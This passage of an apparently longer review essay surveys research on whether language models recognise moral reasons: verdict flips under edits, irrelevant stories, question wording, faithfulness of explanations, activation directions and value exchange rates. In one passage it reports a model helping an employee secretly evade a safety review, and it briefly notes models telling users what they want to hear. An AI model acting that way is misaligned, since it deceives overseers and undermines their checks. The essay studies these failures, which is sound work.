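How often edits flipped a verdict also depended on what the verdict was. Edits flipped 54% of verdicts that blamed nobody and 50.6% of those that blamed everybody, but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other person. Quarrels in which nobody is clearly to blame are close cases, which could explain the difference. But more than half of all the original verdicts blamed the other person, so a model that simply tended to side with the writer would also rarely change those verdicts.

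A flip matters more when it changes whether the model blames the writer. A move from "nobody is at fault" to "the other person is at fault" doesn't, but 58% of the flips did. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen.

The persuasive remarks are harder to classify. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for a cup of Earl Grey, since caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. After an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, self-justification like this raised the share of verdicts against the writer by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3.

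A remark such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" plausibly adds a moral reason, since a habit can be worse than a lapse. Other people's disapproval is at least weak evidence that the man was wrong. His confidence in himself may reflect badly on his character, but the models had to judge whether he was wrong to question the tea, and he did exactly the same thing in both versions.

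### Unrelated stories

A picnic or a bad smell earlier in the day has even less to do with right and wrong. Shaw and colleagues used thirty short stories, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, and placed each one before a choice between two actions. Of these choices, 687 were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore him, and 680 were hard. They tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, which have three or four billion parameters each. (Parameters are the internal numbers that developers adjust in training.)

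These results are easier to interpret because Shaw and colleagues calculated the chance of each answer directly from the model's probabilities, which avoids resampling noise, and because they showed the two options in both orders and averaged the results.

Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. Llama's drop was the largest, at more than 30 percentage points on the easy cases compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, no model dropped much more than ten points, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story to the prompt. When the models judged other people's behaviour, unpleasant stories made Qwen3 4B more likely to answer "It's wrong", by more than 20 points compared with no story and more than 15 compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1 was far steadier, and compared with no story, unpleasant ones had a statistically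 detectable effect only on its easy choices.

The easy cases have clear answers, so this is a failure for the three small models, though perhaps not always a failure of moral recognition. When Qwen3 4B reasoned in writing before choosing, it speculated that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered what such a person would probably do. A bad mood doesn't justify being unkind to a roommate, but it does help predict how someone will behave. The model may have been predicting behaviour rather than making the choice the researchers wanted. This explanation doesn't apply to the judgements of other people, where models were asked only whether an act was wrong. Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help, and the context's effect on Gemma and Llama grew in some cases.

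### The wording of the question

Researchers can also keep the story the same and change only the question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. A second study, with 490 people, varied how the question described the options. Unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

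Suppose Priya's brother-in-law sells counterfeit medicine. She asks a model whether she should report him, and it answers "no". In a new conversation, she asks whether she should keep quiet, and it answers "no" again. The two answers are incompatible, and neither shows which reasons the model recognises.

Later evidence suggests that the answer format, rather than the lack of a moral view, explains such a model's inconsistency. Huang took most of the dilemmas from the same source and asked ten models for ratings as well as yes-or-no answers. The ratings used 24 different wordings, which varied the scale, its direction, the moral term and the course of action in question. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's rating of one dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 from wording to wording, while the yes-or-no answers shifted by as much as 0.9. Resampling accounted for only about a tenth of the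 variation in the ratings. Each model also ranked the dilemmas in much the same order whichever wording Huang used, which is some of the best evidence so far that these models have a stable pattern.

A model's ratings may show that it recognises reasons in an orderly way, even though its one-word answers are disorderly. A company that builds a product on such a model's yes-or-no answers is using a mechanism that fails.

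Apparent steadiness can also be misleading. Huang found three models with almost no apparent bias. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was in fact steady, since the wording hardly affected it even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, and Huang's analysis attributes its low bias score to two large biases that cancelled out. Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning setting, was so decisive that the dilemmas could not show much either way.

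How a bias is measured can also change the result. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed was 0.42 when Huang swapped a single verb, "approve" for "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question instead, the tendency was between 0.07 and 0.13 and not distinguishable from zero.

The order of the options can't be a moral reason either. Wasson and colleagues compared the results from two opposite orders for each model and set of examples, and the results differed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Either the model ranked the wrongs differently, or it had a ranking in only one of the orders, or its choices fitted no ranking in either order but were inconsistent in different places. GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, gave matching results in three of its six comparisons. In one of Grok's comparisons, reversing the order moved physical cruelty from the worst of seven kinds of wrong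 to the second least bad.

The researchers again read the probabilities directly, so the changes aren't resampling noise. They could come from close cases, because each set paired wrongs of similar severity. If all seven were nearly tied for Grok, a slight preference for whichever option came first would have been enough to reverse its ranking. But a model for which cruelty and disloyalty are nearly tied has only a weak ranking. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and used only the first token of the answer, so the result covers snap judgements, not the considered ones that most users of these models now see.

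### Contradictions between written answers

Nokhiz and colleagues let models answer in prose and looked for contradictions in the answers. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts for each of three ethical theories: duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each prompt made a point in the style of its theory and then asked, "Is this morally correct?" Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B answered the 36 prompts. These models have 7 to 20 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025.

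To compare the answers, the researchers and a set of Gemini-based agents translated each one into modal logic, which adds symbols for what must be so and what may be so to ordinary logic. One branch of it deals with obligation. If *O*(*d*) means that *d* is obligatory and *P*(*d*) means that *d* is permitted, then

$$O(d) \Leftrightarrow \neg P(\neg d)$$

An act is obligatory exactly when omitting it is not permitted. Suppose *d* is spreading a library budget evenly over all the branches, and *e* is spending it on the busiest ones. Nobody can do both, so an answer that includes *O*(*d*), meaning *d* is obligatory, contradicts an answer that includes *P*(*e*), meaning *e* is permitted. This method can find conflicts even between answers that share hardly any words.

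The paper's headline result is a contradiction rate of up to 78%, which comes from 7 of 9 pairs of answers in one scenario under one theory. Across the paper's tables, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) are contradictory.

Even 18% is probably too high, judging by the worked examples. In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with dementia asks every morning where her dead husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. In one prompt, the lie is criticized for breaking a universal duty, and Llama is asked whether lying is morally correct. In another, telling the truth is criticized for putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and Llama is asked whether telling the truth is morally correct. The questions concern different acts, so opposite answers would be consistent. Llama's answers were also barely opposed. In one, the moral correctness of the choice depended on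 motives and consequences, and in the other, on weighing honesty against harm. Both can be true, but Nokhiz and colleagues count the pair as inconsistent because the conditions differ.

The library example comes closer to a contradiction, but it depends on the translation. In one answer, Llama called an even split "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". In another, it allowed that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable from a utilitarian point of view. The answers conflict only because the translators rendered the first as an obligation rather than a permission. The prompts also differed in a way that should matter to a utilitarian. In one prompt, money for small rural branches would do the most good, while in the other, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total use.

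Each model answered each prompt only once, so it is unclear how many of the remaining conflicts would disappear on a rerun. The study shows that contradictions in prose can be counted, but it gives little evidence of how often models contradict themselves.

### Making the wrong more serious

Model C would pass all of these checks, so we also need to test whether verdicts change when they should. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether models could tell when breaking a rule, such as the rule against jumping a queue, is permissible. According to Nokhiz and colleagues' summary, the models of the time did not capture how flexibly people adjust their judgements to context. Fränken and colleagues found progress in 2024. On their generated dilemmas, the verdicts of GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023, depended on whether the harm was a means or a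 side effect and on whether it was avoidable, as people's did.

The evidence is less clear on whether models are sensitive to the difference between acting and failing to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models usually preferred inaction in moral dilemmas, and more strongly than people did. Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction matters, so a preference for inaction is not in itself a failure to recognize moral reasons. But a preference this strong could keep the other reasons in a case from affecting a model's answer.

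*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closest to a graded series. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The seriousness of the crime rises in four steps. The fraud, for example, grows from $20 on a travel expense claim to $20,000. Each prompt asks whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model would. Six models each received 1,296 prompts. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, which came out between late 2024 and August 2025.

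As expected, all six models favoured reporting more often when the crime was more serious and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness. On average, they predicted that people would report in only about half of the cases, and this prediction depended heavily on both factors. Their verdicts on whether reporting was *right* hardly changed. Every model's median rate of judging it right, across the sixteen combinations of seriousness and closeness, was above 90%.

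This is mildly encouraging evidence that models recognise how serious a wrong is, because the order was correct and the movement was too systematic to be noise. But the range was small, partly because the mildest cases were not mild enough. Most people would agree that it is at least all right to report a colleague who pads an expense claim by $20, so a "yes" there is reasonable and leaves no room for the verdict to change as the sums increase. Asking whether reporting is *required* would have left more room. Every "yes" also counted as a vote for reporting, so the experiment can't separate a firm moral view from a bias towards the word "yes".

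Many people think that being someone's sister is a reason not to turn him in, though perhaps not a sufficient one. The models clearly had the information that witnesses act on such ties, because they used it to predict behaviour, but they gave closeness very little weight in their own verdicts. Verdicts alone can't show whether this reflects a possibly defensible view about loyalty and crime, or whether the models are like a person who knows that others care about something but doesn't see it as a reason herself.

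The researchers asked four human annotators to judge whether the crimes in 80 of the cases *should* be reported. These judgements had rank correlations of around 0.9 or higher with the models' predictions of what people *do*. If the annotators followed their instructions, people's moral verdicts vary with seriousness and closeness much as the models expect people's behaviour to, and the models' own moral verdicts differ from both. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just four annotators and they agreed unanimously on only 61% of the cases.

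### Finding the facts that matter

All of these scenarios make it fairly clear what to consider, as when a prompt mentions a burglary and a best friend. Kilov and colleagues test recognition more directly, using cluttered stories that leave out morally loaded words. They compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with both ordinary people and professional philosophers. A separate group of 586 people chose, from pairs of answers, the one that better identified the morally important features.

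On these cluttered stories, the ratings imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer would beat an ordinary person's 41% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. On the older, tidier stories, GPT-4o's answer would have beaten a person's 58% of the time.

These gaps are statistically reliable but not huge, and the comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each story but always used a model's first answer. The philosophers did no better than anyone else. Perhaps moral training doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday stories, or perhaps untrained raters were rewarding something else, such as clear prose. Still, this is the only one of these experiments in which models had to find the reasons rather than respond to them, and three of the six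 models did it worse than people. The weakness appeared in the first step, when models listed a story's features. After that step, raters saw no significant difference between the models' reasons or conclusions and those of ordinary people.

### Reasoning and newer models

Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning in writing first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) and found them modestly more stable. Changing only how the question was asked flipped 19.4% of their verdicts, compared with 22% to 28% for the ordinary models. The models that published their reasoning rechecked their conclusions in 45.8% of cases, but verdicts were least stable in the cases with the most rechecking. Rechecking probably didn't cause the instability, because different models tended to recheck on the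 same disputes, which suggests that hard cases led to both.

Reasoning helped more in other experiments. Shaw and colleagues found that it reduced the effect of the unrelated stories but didn't remove it. In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5's inconsistency between "approve" and "oppose" was 0.91 without reasoning, and reasoning reduced it by 0.70. It reduced Claude Opus 5's by 0.28. It didn't change GPT-5.6-Luna's score on the same measure, although a bias hidden by that score fell by half. A model may also not reason even when a reasoning setting is on. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 skipped its reasoning on 99.1% of Huang's questions.

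The flip rates for edited quarrels come from tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, and they may not hold for systems released since. The newest models in any of these experiments are Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, which Huang tested in the summer of 2026. Huang found that newer and larger models were not generally less biased, which is a reason not to expect the problem of wording to fade by itself. But Huang never changed the stories, so this result is little evidence about how models respond when the story changes.

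Results can also go out of date without a new release. Between two rounds of testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse questions about two of Huang's dilemmas, both concerning a vet, although the model's name had stayed the same. In one round, it refused at least 471 of 480 such questions with reasoning off, and none with a fixed reasoning budget.

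## Whether a model's stated reasons fit its verdicts

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether a self-driving car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

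The men died in both versions. Someone who believed the model's explanation would have predicted the second verdict wrongly, while someone who ignored it might have guessed that the model was sparing women. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per prompt, so the swerve could be due to chance. If GPT-5.2 nearly always goes straight in both versions, its explanation is roughly right and the swerve was a rare exception. If it swerves about half the time, its stated principle wasn't determining its verdicts.

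Counting flipped verdicts would not have exposed the explanation. Fischer and Ravizza's imagined interviewer would have asked for it.

### What an interview can show

The interviewer asks Edwina what would have stopped her from helping Edward. Her answer is in effect a forecast of her own behaviour in hypothetical cases, so she doesn't have to introspect and report what caused her to help. Nobody can check most of Edwina's forecasts, but a tester can check a model's by running the cases.

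Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the tested model's answer, then guesses how the tested model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the value of the explanations is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

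If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.3.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations of itself contain some information that an outsider lacks. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors, and the figure was still 6% to 9% for the leading models. Only one of the seven sets of questions was about morality, and the others covered topics such as heart disease and bank marketing, so the average gain may not hold for moral verdicts.

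### Reasons before the verdict and after it

A model writes one token at a time, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have helped produce it. The model generates the explanation as a plausible continuation of the question and verdict. The explanation may still be accurate, since the same internal processing could have produced both, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. If the reasons come first, the model generates its verdict from text that includes them, so they could have influenced it.

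*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, concludes that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect real introspection. A model may give a coherent but misleading rationale because it tends to produce what users want to hear, and its explanation of the same answer can change from one run to the next.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters whether a model gives its reasoning before or after its decision. They wrote 640 versions of the self-driving car dilemma, varying the number of people in each group and their age, gender, fitness and social status. Each model answered every version five times with its reasoning first and five times with its decision first. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the stated reasons into eight consequentialist types, which concern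 outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight deontological types, which concern duties or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable.

About 53% of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned first, and nearly 62% were when they decided first. On average, the reasoning written before a decision was close to an even split, although the abstract describes it as favouring duties.

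The order also changed the decisions. On a scale from 0 for always saving the smaller group to 1 for always saving the larger, the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. So they saved fewer people when they decided first, even though they talked more about outcomes. These results can be consistent, because the consequentialist reasons include a person's future contribution to society. A model that saves one doctor and lets five criminals die can cite the doctor's future patients. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that decides first relies on associations it learned about kinds of people, then justifies the result. They also found that how often models saved the larger group was more closely related to the reasons they gave before deciding than to those they gave after. This comparison was between models, so it doesn't show that the reasons produced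 any particular decision.

Reasoning before a verdict and explaining it afterward count as separate mechanisms, so a tester who lets the model reason first may learn little about a product that gives its verdict immediately and explains it only when asked.

Samway and colleagues also found some evidence of receptivity. Every model cited duties more when the two groups were the same size and outcomes more when one group was larger, as one would expect if stated reasons follow the facts.

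### The charge of imitation

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, think models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without being them, which they call moral ventriloquism. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The others concern a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise.

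Other models then graded each response on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at stage 1 want to avoid punishment, those at stage 4 care about rules and social order, and those at stage 6 appeal to universal principles. About half of human adults reason at stage 4, and roughly a fifth at stages 5 and 6. Of the models' responses, 86% were at stages 5 and 6, and even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged above 5.

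Kasat and colleagues found that, overall, the stage of a model's reasoning broadly matched its choice of action, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues consider typical of stages 3 and 4. The large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1, did this least.

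Part of that mismatch may come from the scoring. Kasat and colleagues treat breaking a rule as the principled choice, but a doctor who tells a patient the truth because the patient has a right to know is following a rule for a principled reason. Kohlberg graded people's reasoning, not their choices, because a person at any stage can defend either choice. The relevant mismatch here would be a model saying that the patient's right to know is decisive and then advising the doctor to lie.

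#### How uniform the responses were

The other striking result concerns uniformity, which Kasat and colleagues measure with the intraclass correlation. Roughly, this is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from differences between the things being scored:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Kasat and colleagues compared the Kohlberg stages of thirteen models across six dilemmas using the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is close to 1 if each model's stage is almost the same on every dilemma while different models have different stages. It is 0.5 if a model's stage varies as much from dilemma to dilemma as stages vary between models. The paper reports an ICC above 0.90 for every model, against less than 0.60 for people, so a model's stage hardly depended on which dilemma it was discussing.

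Giving the same reason for every verdict could count against receptivity. Suppose a model explains its verdicts on the lifeboat, the stolen food and the broken promise by citing human dignity each time, in much the same words. An interviewer would not learn which facts in each story mattered, or whether any did. The model's stated reasons would be as insensitive to differences between cases as verdicts that condemn Omar for every noise, from a faint hum to one that deafens his neighbour.

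The study doesn't establish that the models did this, because a stage measures how abstract a reason is. "The patient has a right to know" and "a life matters more than the druggist's profit" are different reasons that a grader could easily put at the same stage. The verdicts also varied between dilemmas, with nearly all the models breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas and nearly all following it in the doctor's dilemma. The ICC is hard to interpret too. The calculation Kasat and colleagues describe would give one figure for the whole group of models, but they report one for each model and describe DeepSeek V3.1's as notably low in one caption.

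They also admit that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers reward in training, so a high score might show only that the graders and the trainers like the same kind of language.

#### What six famous dilemmas leave out

Each dilemma appeared in a single version, with no change to the price of the drug or to whether Heinz's wife wanted treatment, so the study can't show which facts would have changed a verdict. Thoughtful people also disagree about these dilemmas, which makes it difficult to call any verdict a failure to recognise a reason. Finally, the dilemmas include the morally important facts and little else, as in a trolley story that mentions only the trolley, the track and the people on it, so the model doesn't have to pick those facts out. Kilov and colleagues find this weakness in much of the research.

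They are also very famous, which again raises the problem that test scenarios may appear in a model's training data. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, raise this problem for moral tests in general in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They want new questions, designed so that a model can't do well by predicting what people hope to hear, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy.

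Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them based on morally relevant considerations. A competent model would treat lying to one's spouse as usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and its verdict would not depend on whether the lie was told on a Monday or a Tuesday. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might.

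Imitation is a greater worry for models than for people. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, points out that until recently everything that could give reasons could also answer for what it did, so asking for reasons was a good way to find out whom to hold responsible. Language models are the first things that might give reasons without being able to answer for what they do.

### What the activations add

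Kasat and colleagues accept that proving their hypothesis would require looking inside the models, not just at their behaviour. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside 14 models, but to answer a different question. They started from moral foundations theory, the psychological theory that people's moral concerns fall into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

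As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. Yu and colleagues recorded these for about 200 short scenarios on each foundation. To find a direction for loyalty, for example, they subtracted the average activations for the other scenarios from the average for the loyalty scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled, and posts about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction. This held for all five foundations in all seven models that had only learned to predict text. Later training strengthened some of these existing directions and weakened others.

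They also added a direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes. Adding the care direction raised its care scores, and subtracting it lowered them. The answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation.

This is evidence that moral language in these models isn't just a surface feature added at the end of training. It is weaker evidence against imitation, since an excellent imitator would also need to distinguish a story about betrayal from one about cruelty. A model could also make that distinction without counting either as a reason, just as Tony knows that a slap will hurt you but doesn't count that as a reason not to slap you.

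The directions could not replace an interview either. Pushing a model along the care direction shows the effect of the push, not what led to a verdict without it. The questionnaires asked about general attitudes, whereas an interviewer wants to know why the agent gave a particular verdict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that current tools are poor at answering that kind of question. They had AI agents look for odd behaviour in models and edit the prompts until the agents found what caused it. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The cause was a line in the system prompt telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold", which does not justify deceiving the lawyers.

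They then asked another model to predict, from a transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Giving it any of three tools that read activations didn't improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one led to the other. Most of the cases weren't about morality, and the same tools have helped researchers find behaviours deliberately planted in a model. Still, in these cases the tools didn't reveal what led to the behaviour, as a good interview is supposed to.

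In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) doubts that anyone will be able to read a model's beliefs from its activations in the foreseeable future. Methods that seem to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true can fail when someone negates the statement, and researchers can't yet read beliefs from human brains either.

Activations could help answer the narrower question of where a model's judgment goes wrong. Suppose a model never condemns an injury to a man just out of prison. A tester could check whether the care direction in its activations responds as strongly to his injury as to a surgeon's. If it does, the model probably detects the harm but gives it no weight. If it doesn't, the problem starts earlier, with detecting the harm.

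### People justify themselves afterwards too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the others. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. If people routinely invent reasons after the fact and are still responsible, it seems unfair to disqualify a model for doing the same.

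The reply is fair, and it means that a false explanation alone isn't enough to conclude that an agent lacks receptivity. But it doesn't make the model's explanations any more reliable, and we usually have far more evidence about a person. If someone tells her friends that she never breaks promises for convenience, they will point it out the next time she does. A model's explanation normally disappears with the conversation, and nobody holds the model to it in the next one.

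A test could look at how a model responds after it makes a mistake. Fleig-Goldstein, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza among others, holds that an agent can make mistakes and still be a moral agent, as long as other people can get it to see the error and respond appropriately. The agent shows its commitment to a norm by accepting criticism and trying to do better.

Two of Fleig-Goldstein's examples show how responses to correction can fail. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 kept its answer of 6. When someone asked an image generator for a room with no elephant, it might draw the elephant, apologise, and draw it again. So an agent has to resist bad corrections as well as accept good ones, and the good ones have to change what it does next.

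The model that saw nothing wrong with evicting a tenant recovering from surgery might change its verdict when the user objects that she can't lift anything for a month. If it then brings up a different tenant's broken leg without prompting a few questions later, that is some evidence that it can recognise illness as a reason. If it apologises but overlooks the broken leg, it resembles the image generator. The user can also object that the tenant has red hair, because a model that changes its verdict just as readily for that reason is only being agreeable.

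A model that corrects its verdict after a user points out a reason has achieved less than one that notices the reason unaided. The correction also may not last, because Fleig-Goldstein considers only what a model can learn within a conversation. Unless the system stores something from that conversation, the model will give the next landlord its original verdict.

### An interview that could catch a mismatch

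If stated reasons are forecasts, the interviewer should collect them before the verdicts. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, did this with rules about refusing harmful requests. In a new conversation, Mittal asked each model when it would refuse a given kind of request, when it would comply and whether the framing mattered. Mittal then tested the model on real requests without showing it the rule it had stated, and calculated how often its behaviour matched that rule. The scores ran from 0.245 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.80 for o4-mini. However, o4-mini's score leaves out 13 of the 45 kinds of request, for which it gave no rule clear enough to test.

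The same design would work for moral verdicts:

1. In a new conversation, ask the model for its rule about a kind of case, including the exceptions. Do this several times, because the rule may change from run to run.
2. Discard rules that would fit anything. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a way of training models to be consistent with themselves, counts a stated principle only if it addresses the topic of the request. "Weigh everyone's interests with care" fails.
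3. Have people who have seen the rule, but none of the model's verdicts, write new cases and record what the rule implies for each. Some cases should change a fact that the rule mentions, and others a fact that it leaves out.
4. Collect the model's verdicts many times over in separate conversations, under its normal settings and without the rule.
5. Have other people predict the verdicts, half of them with the rule and half without.

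Suppose a model says that breaking a promise is wrong unless the other person releases you or keeping it would seriously harm someone. Without seeing this rule, people correctly predict the model's usual verdict in 28 of 40 new cases. With the rule, they get 34 right. Their errors fall from 12 to 6, a gain of 0.5, which is higher than for any model in Mayne and colleagues' study. Now suppose that five of the six remaining errors involve promises to companies, which the model says people may break for trivial reasons. Then the stated rule leaves out something that affects the model's verdicts, and the tester knows to investigate promises to companies.

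Elevated language can't raise this score by itself. If a model speaks eloquently about dignity but its words don't help anyone predict its verdicts, the gain is zero. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures would have failed this test as soon as someone swapped the men and the women, provided that its change of verdict wasn't a fluke.

A test can also add pressure from the user. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) includes a test in which models first rate, from 1 to 7, how firmly they intend to judge independently, and then face moral dilemmas in which the user may suggest an answer. If a model promises independence and then agrees with whatever the user suggests, its verdicts don't match its stated intention, a mismatch that no rule about promises would have revealed.

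Finally, the tester shows the model some of its mismatches, mixed with a few false accusations in which the verdict did fit the rule. For a real mismatch, the model could reasonably change the verdict, change the rule or point out a relevant difference between the cases, such as that a company loses less from a broken promise than a friend does. For a false accusation, it should keep both its verdict and its rule. The tester then writes new cases and scores the model's current rule on those alone, because a model that adds an exception for each mismatch can make its rule fit every verdict it has already given.

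## Whose standard decides that a pattern is understandable

Fischer and Ravizza's observer has to judge the pattern in light of the agent's own values and beliefs and also, in McKenna's summary, check it objectively. With people, these two tasks seldom conflict, because we know a friend's values from years of watching what she gives up and what makes her angry, and don't have to infer them from the one decision we are judging.

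A model's verdicts may be nearly all the evidence we have of its values. Suppose a model says it is wrong for a doctor to lie to Alice about her test results but fine to lie to Bob about his. We could call this erratic, or suppose that the model cares about honesty towards women. If it then permits lying to Carol, who is under forty, we can suppose that it cares only about honesty towards women over forty. By adding enough exceptions, we can find values to fit any set of verdicts, so every model would meet the condition that its pattern be understandable.

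Something therefore has to limit which values the observer may attribute to the model. The limit could come from the model's real values (if we can discover them), from the judgement of ordinary people, experts or other models, or from a formal measure that needs no observer.

An invented model will help to compare them. Model E recognises pain as a reason, whoever feels it, and never changes its verdict when someone repeats the question. But it measures pain by multiplying its peak intensity by the number of times it starts, and ignores how long it lasts. If Omar's machine gives his neighbour a steady headache from nine to five, Model E counts one headache. If he stops for an hour at noon, and her head clears until he starts again, it counts two. The break can therefore change Model E's verdict from "permitted" to "wrong", even though the neighbour says she was glad of it.

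Model E would do well on the test. It condemns causing deafness more readily than causing a headache, and it treats surgeons and former prisoners alike. It ranks an hour-long headache the same as one that lasts all evening, but ties don't count as order violations.

### An observer who knows the model's values

The example of the dinner guest supports using this observer, because her refusals made sense once her host knew what she cared about. A host who judged her by his own values would fault her for having unusual values, even though she handles reasons perfectly well.

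Model E easily meets this standard, because an observer who knows that it objects to the onset of pain can predict its verdict on a nurse who pauses while changing a burn dressing.

The objection is that we may have invented the values to fit. A natural reply is to learn them from something other than the verdicts under test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offer a way of doing so. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome *x* a score $m_x$ and a spread $s_x$, choosing the numbers so that this formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

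$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right)$$

Here *P* is the chance of choosing *x* over *y*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and *x* scores one point higher, the model should choose *x* 76% of the time.

If a model firmly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as models grew, and that for the largest models they made up less than 1% of the sampled triples. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. If so, an observer could learn a model's values from its preferences about parrots and money, then check whether its verdicts on Omar fit those values.

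#### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how a model trades one good against another. For each country they fitted a curve to the scores for saving *N* lives there:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Researchers calculated how many lives in one country scored the same as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives scored the same as one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

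A large exchange rate can mean two different things. If two countries share the same slope *a*, the rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

The exchange rate grows when the model gives more weight to nationality, and also when it gives less weight to numbers. An invented model with *a* = 0.3, a gap of 0.69 between the two values of *b*, and spreads of 1 has an exchange rate of ten to one. Yet it would choose one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 69% of the time, and two lives over one in the same country only 56% of the time. Its main defect is that it barely responds to the number of lives.

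*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's preference for some countries over others depended on forcing it to choose. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. This may be its considered view or an answer it was trained to give. The forced choices are still informative, since a model with no preference should divide them evenly, and GPT-4o did not. An observer who wanted to know its values would have to decide which set of answers to believe.

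#### Whether the values stay put

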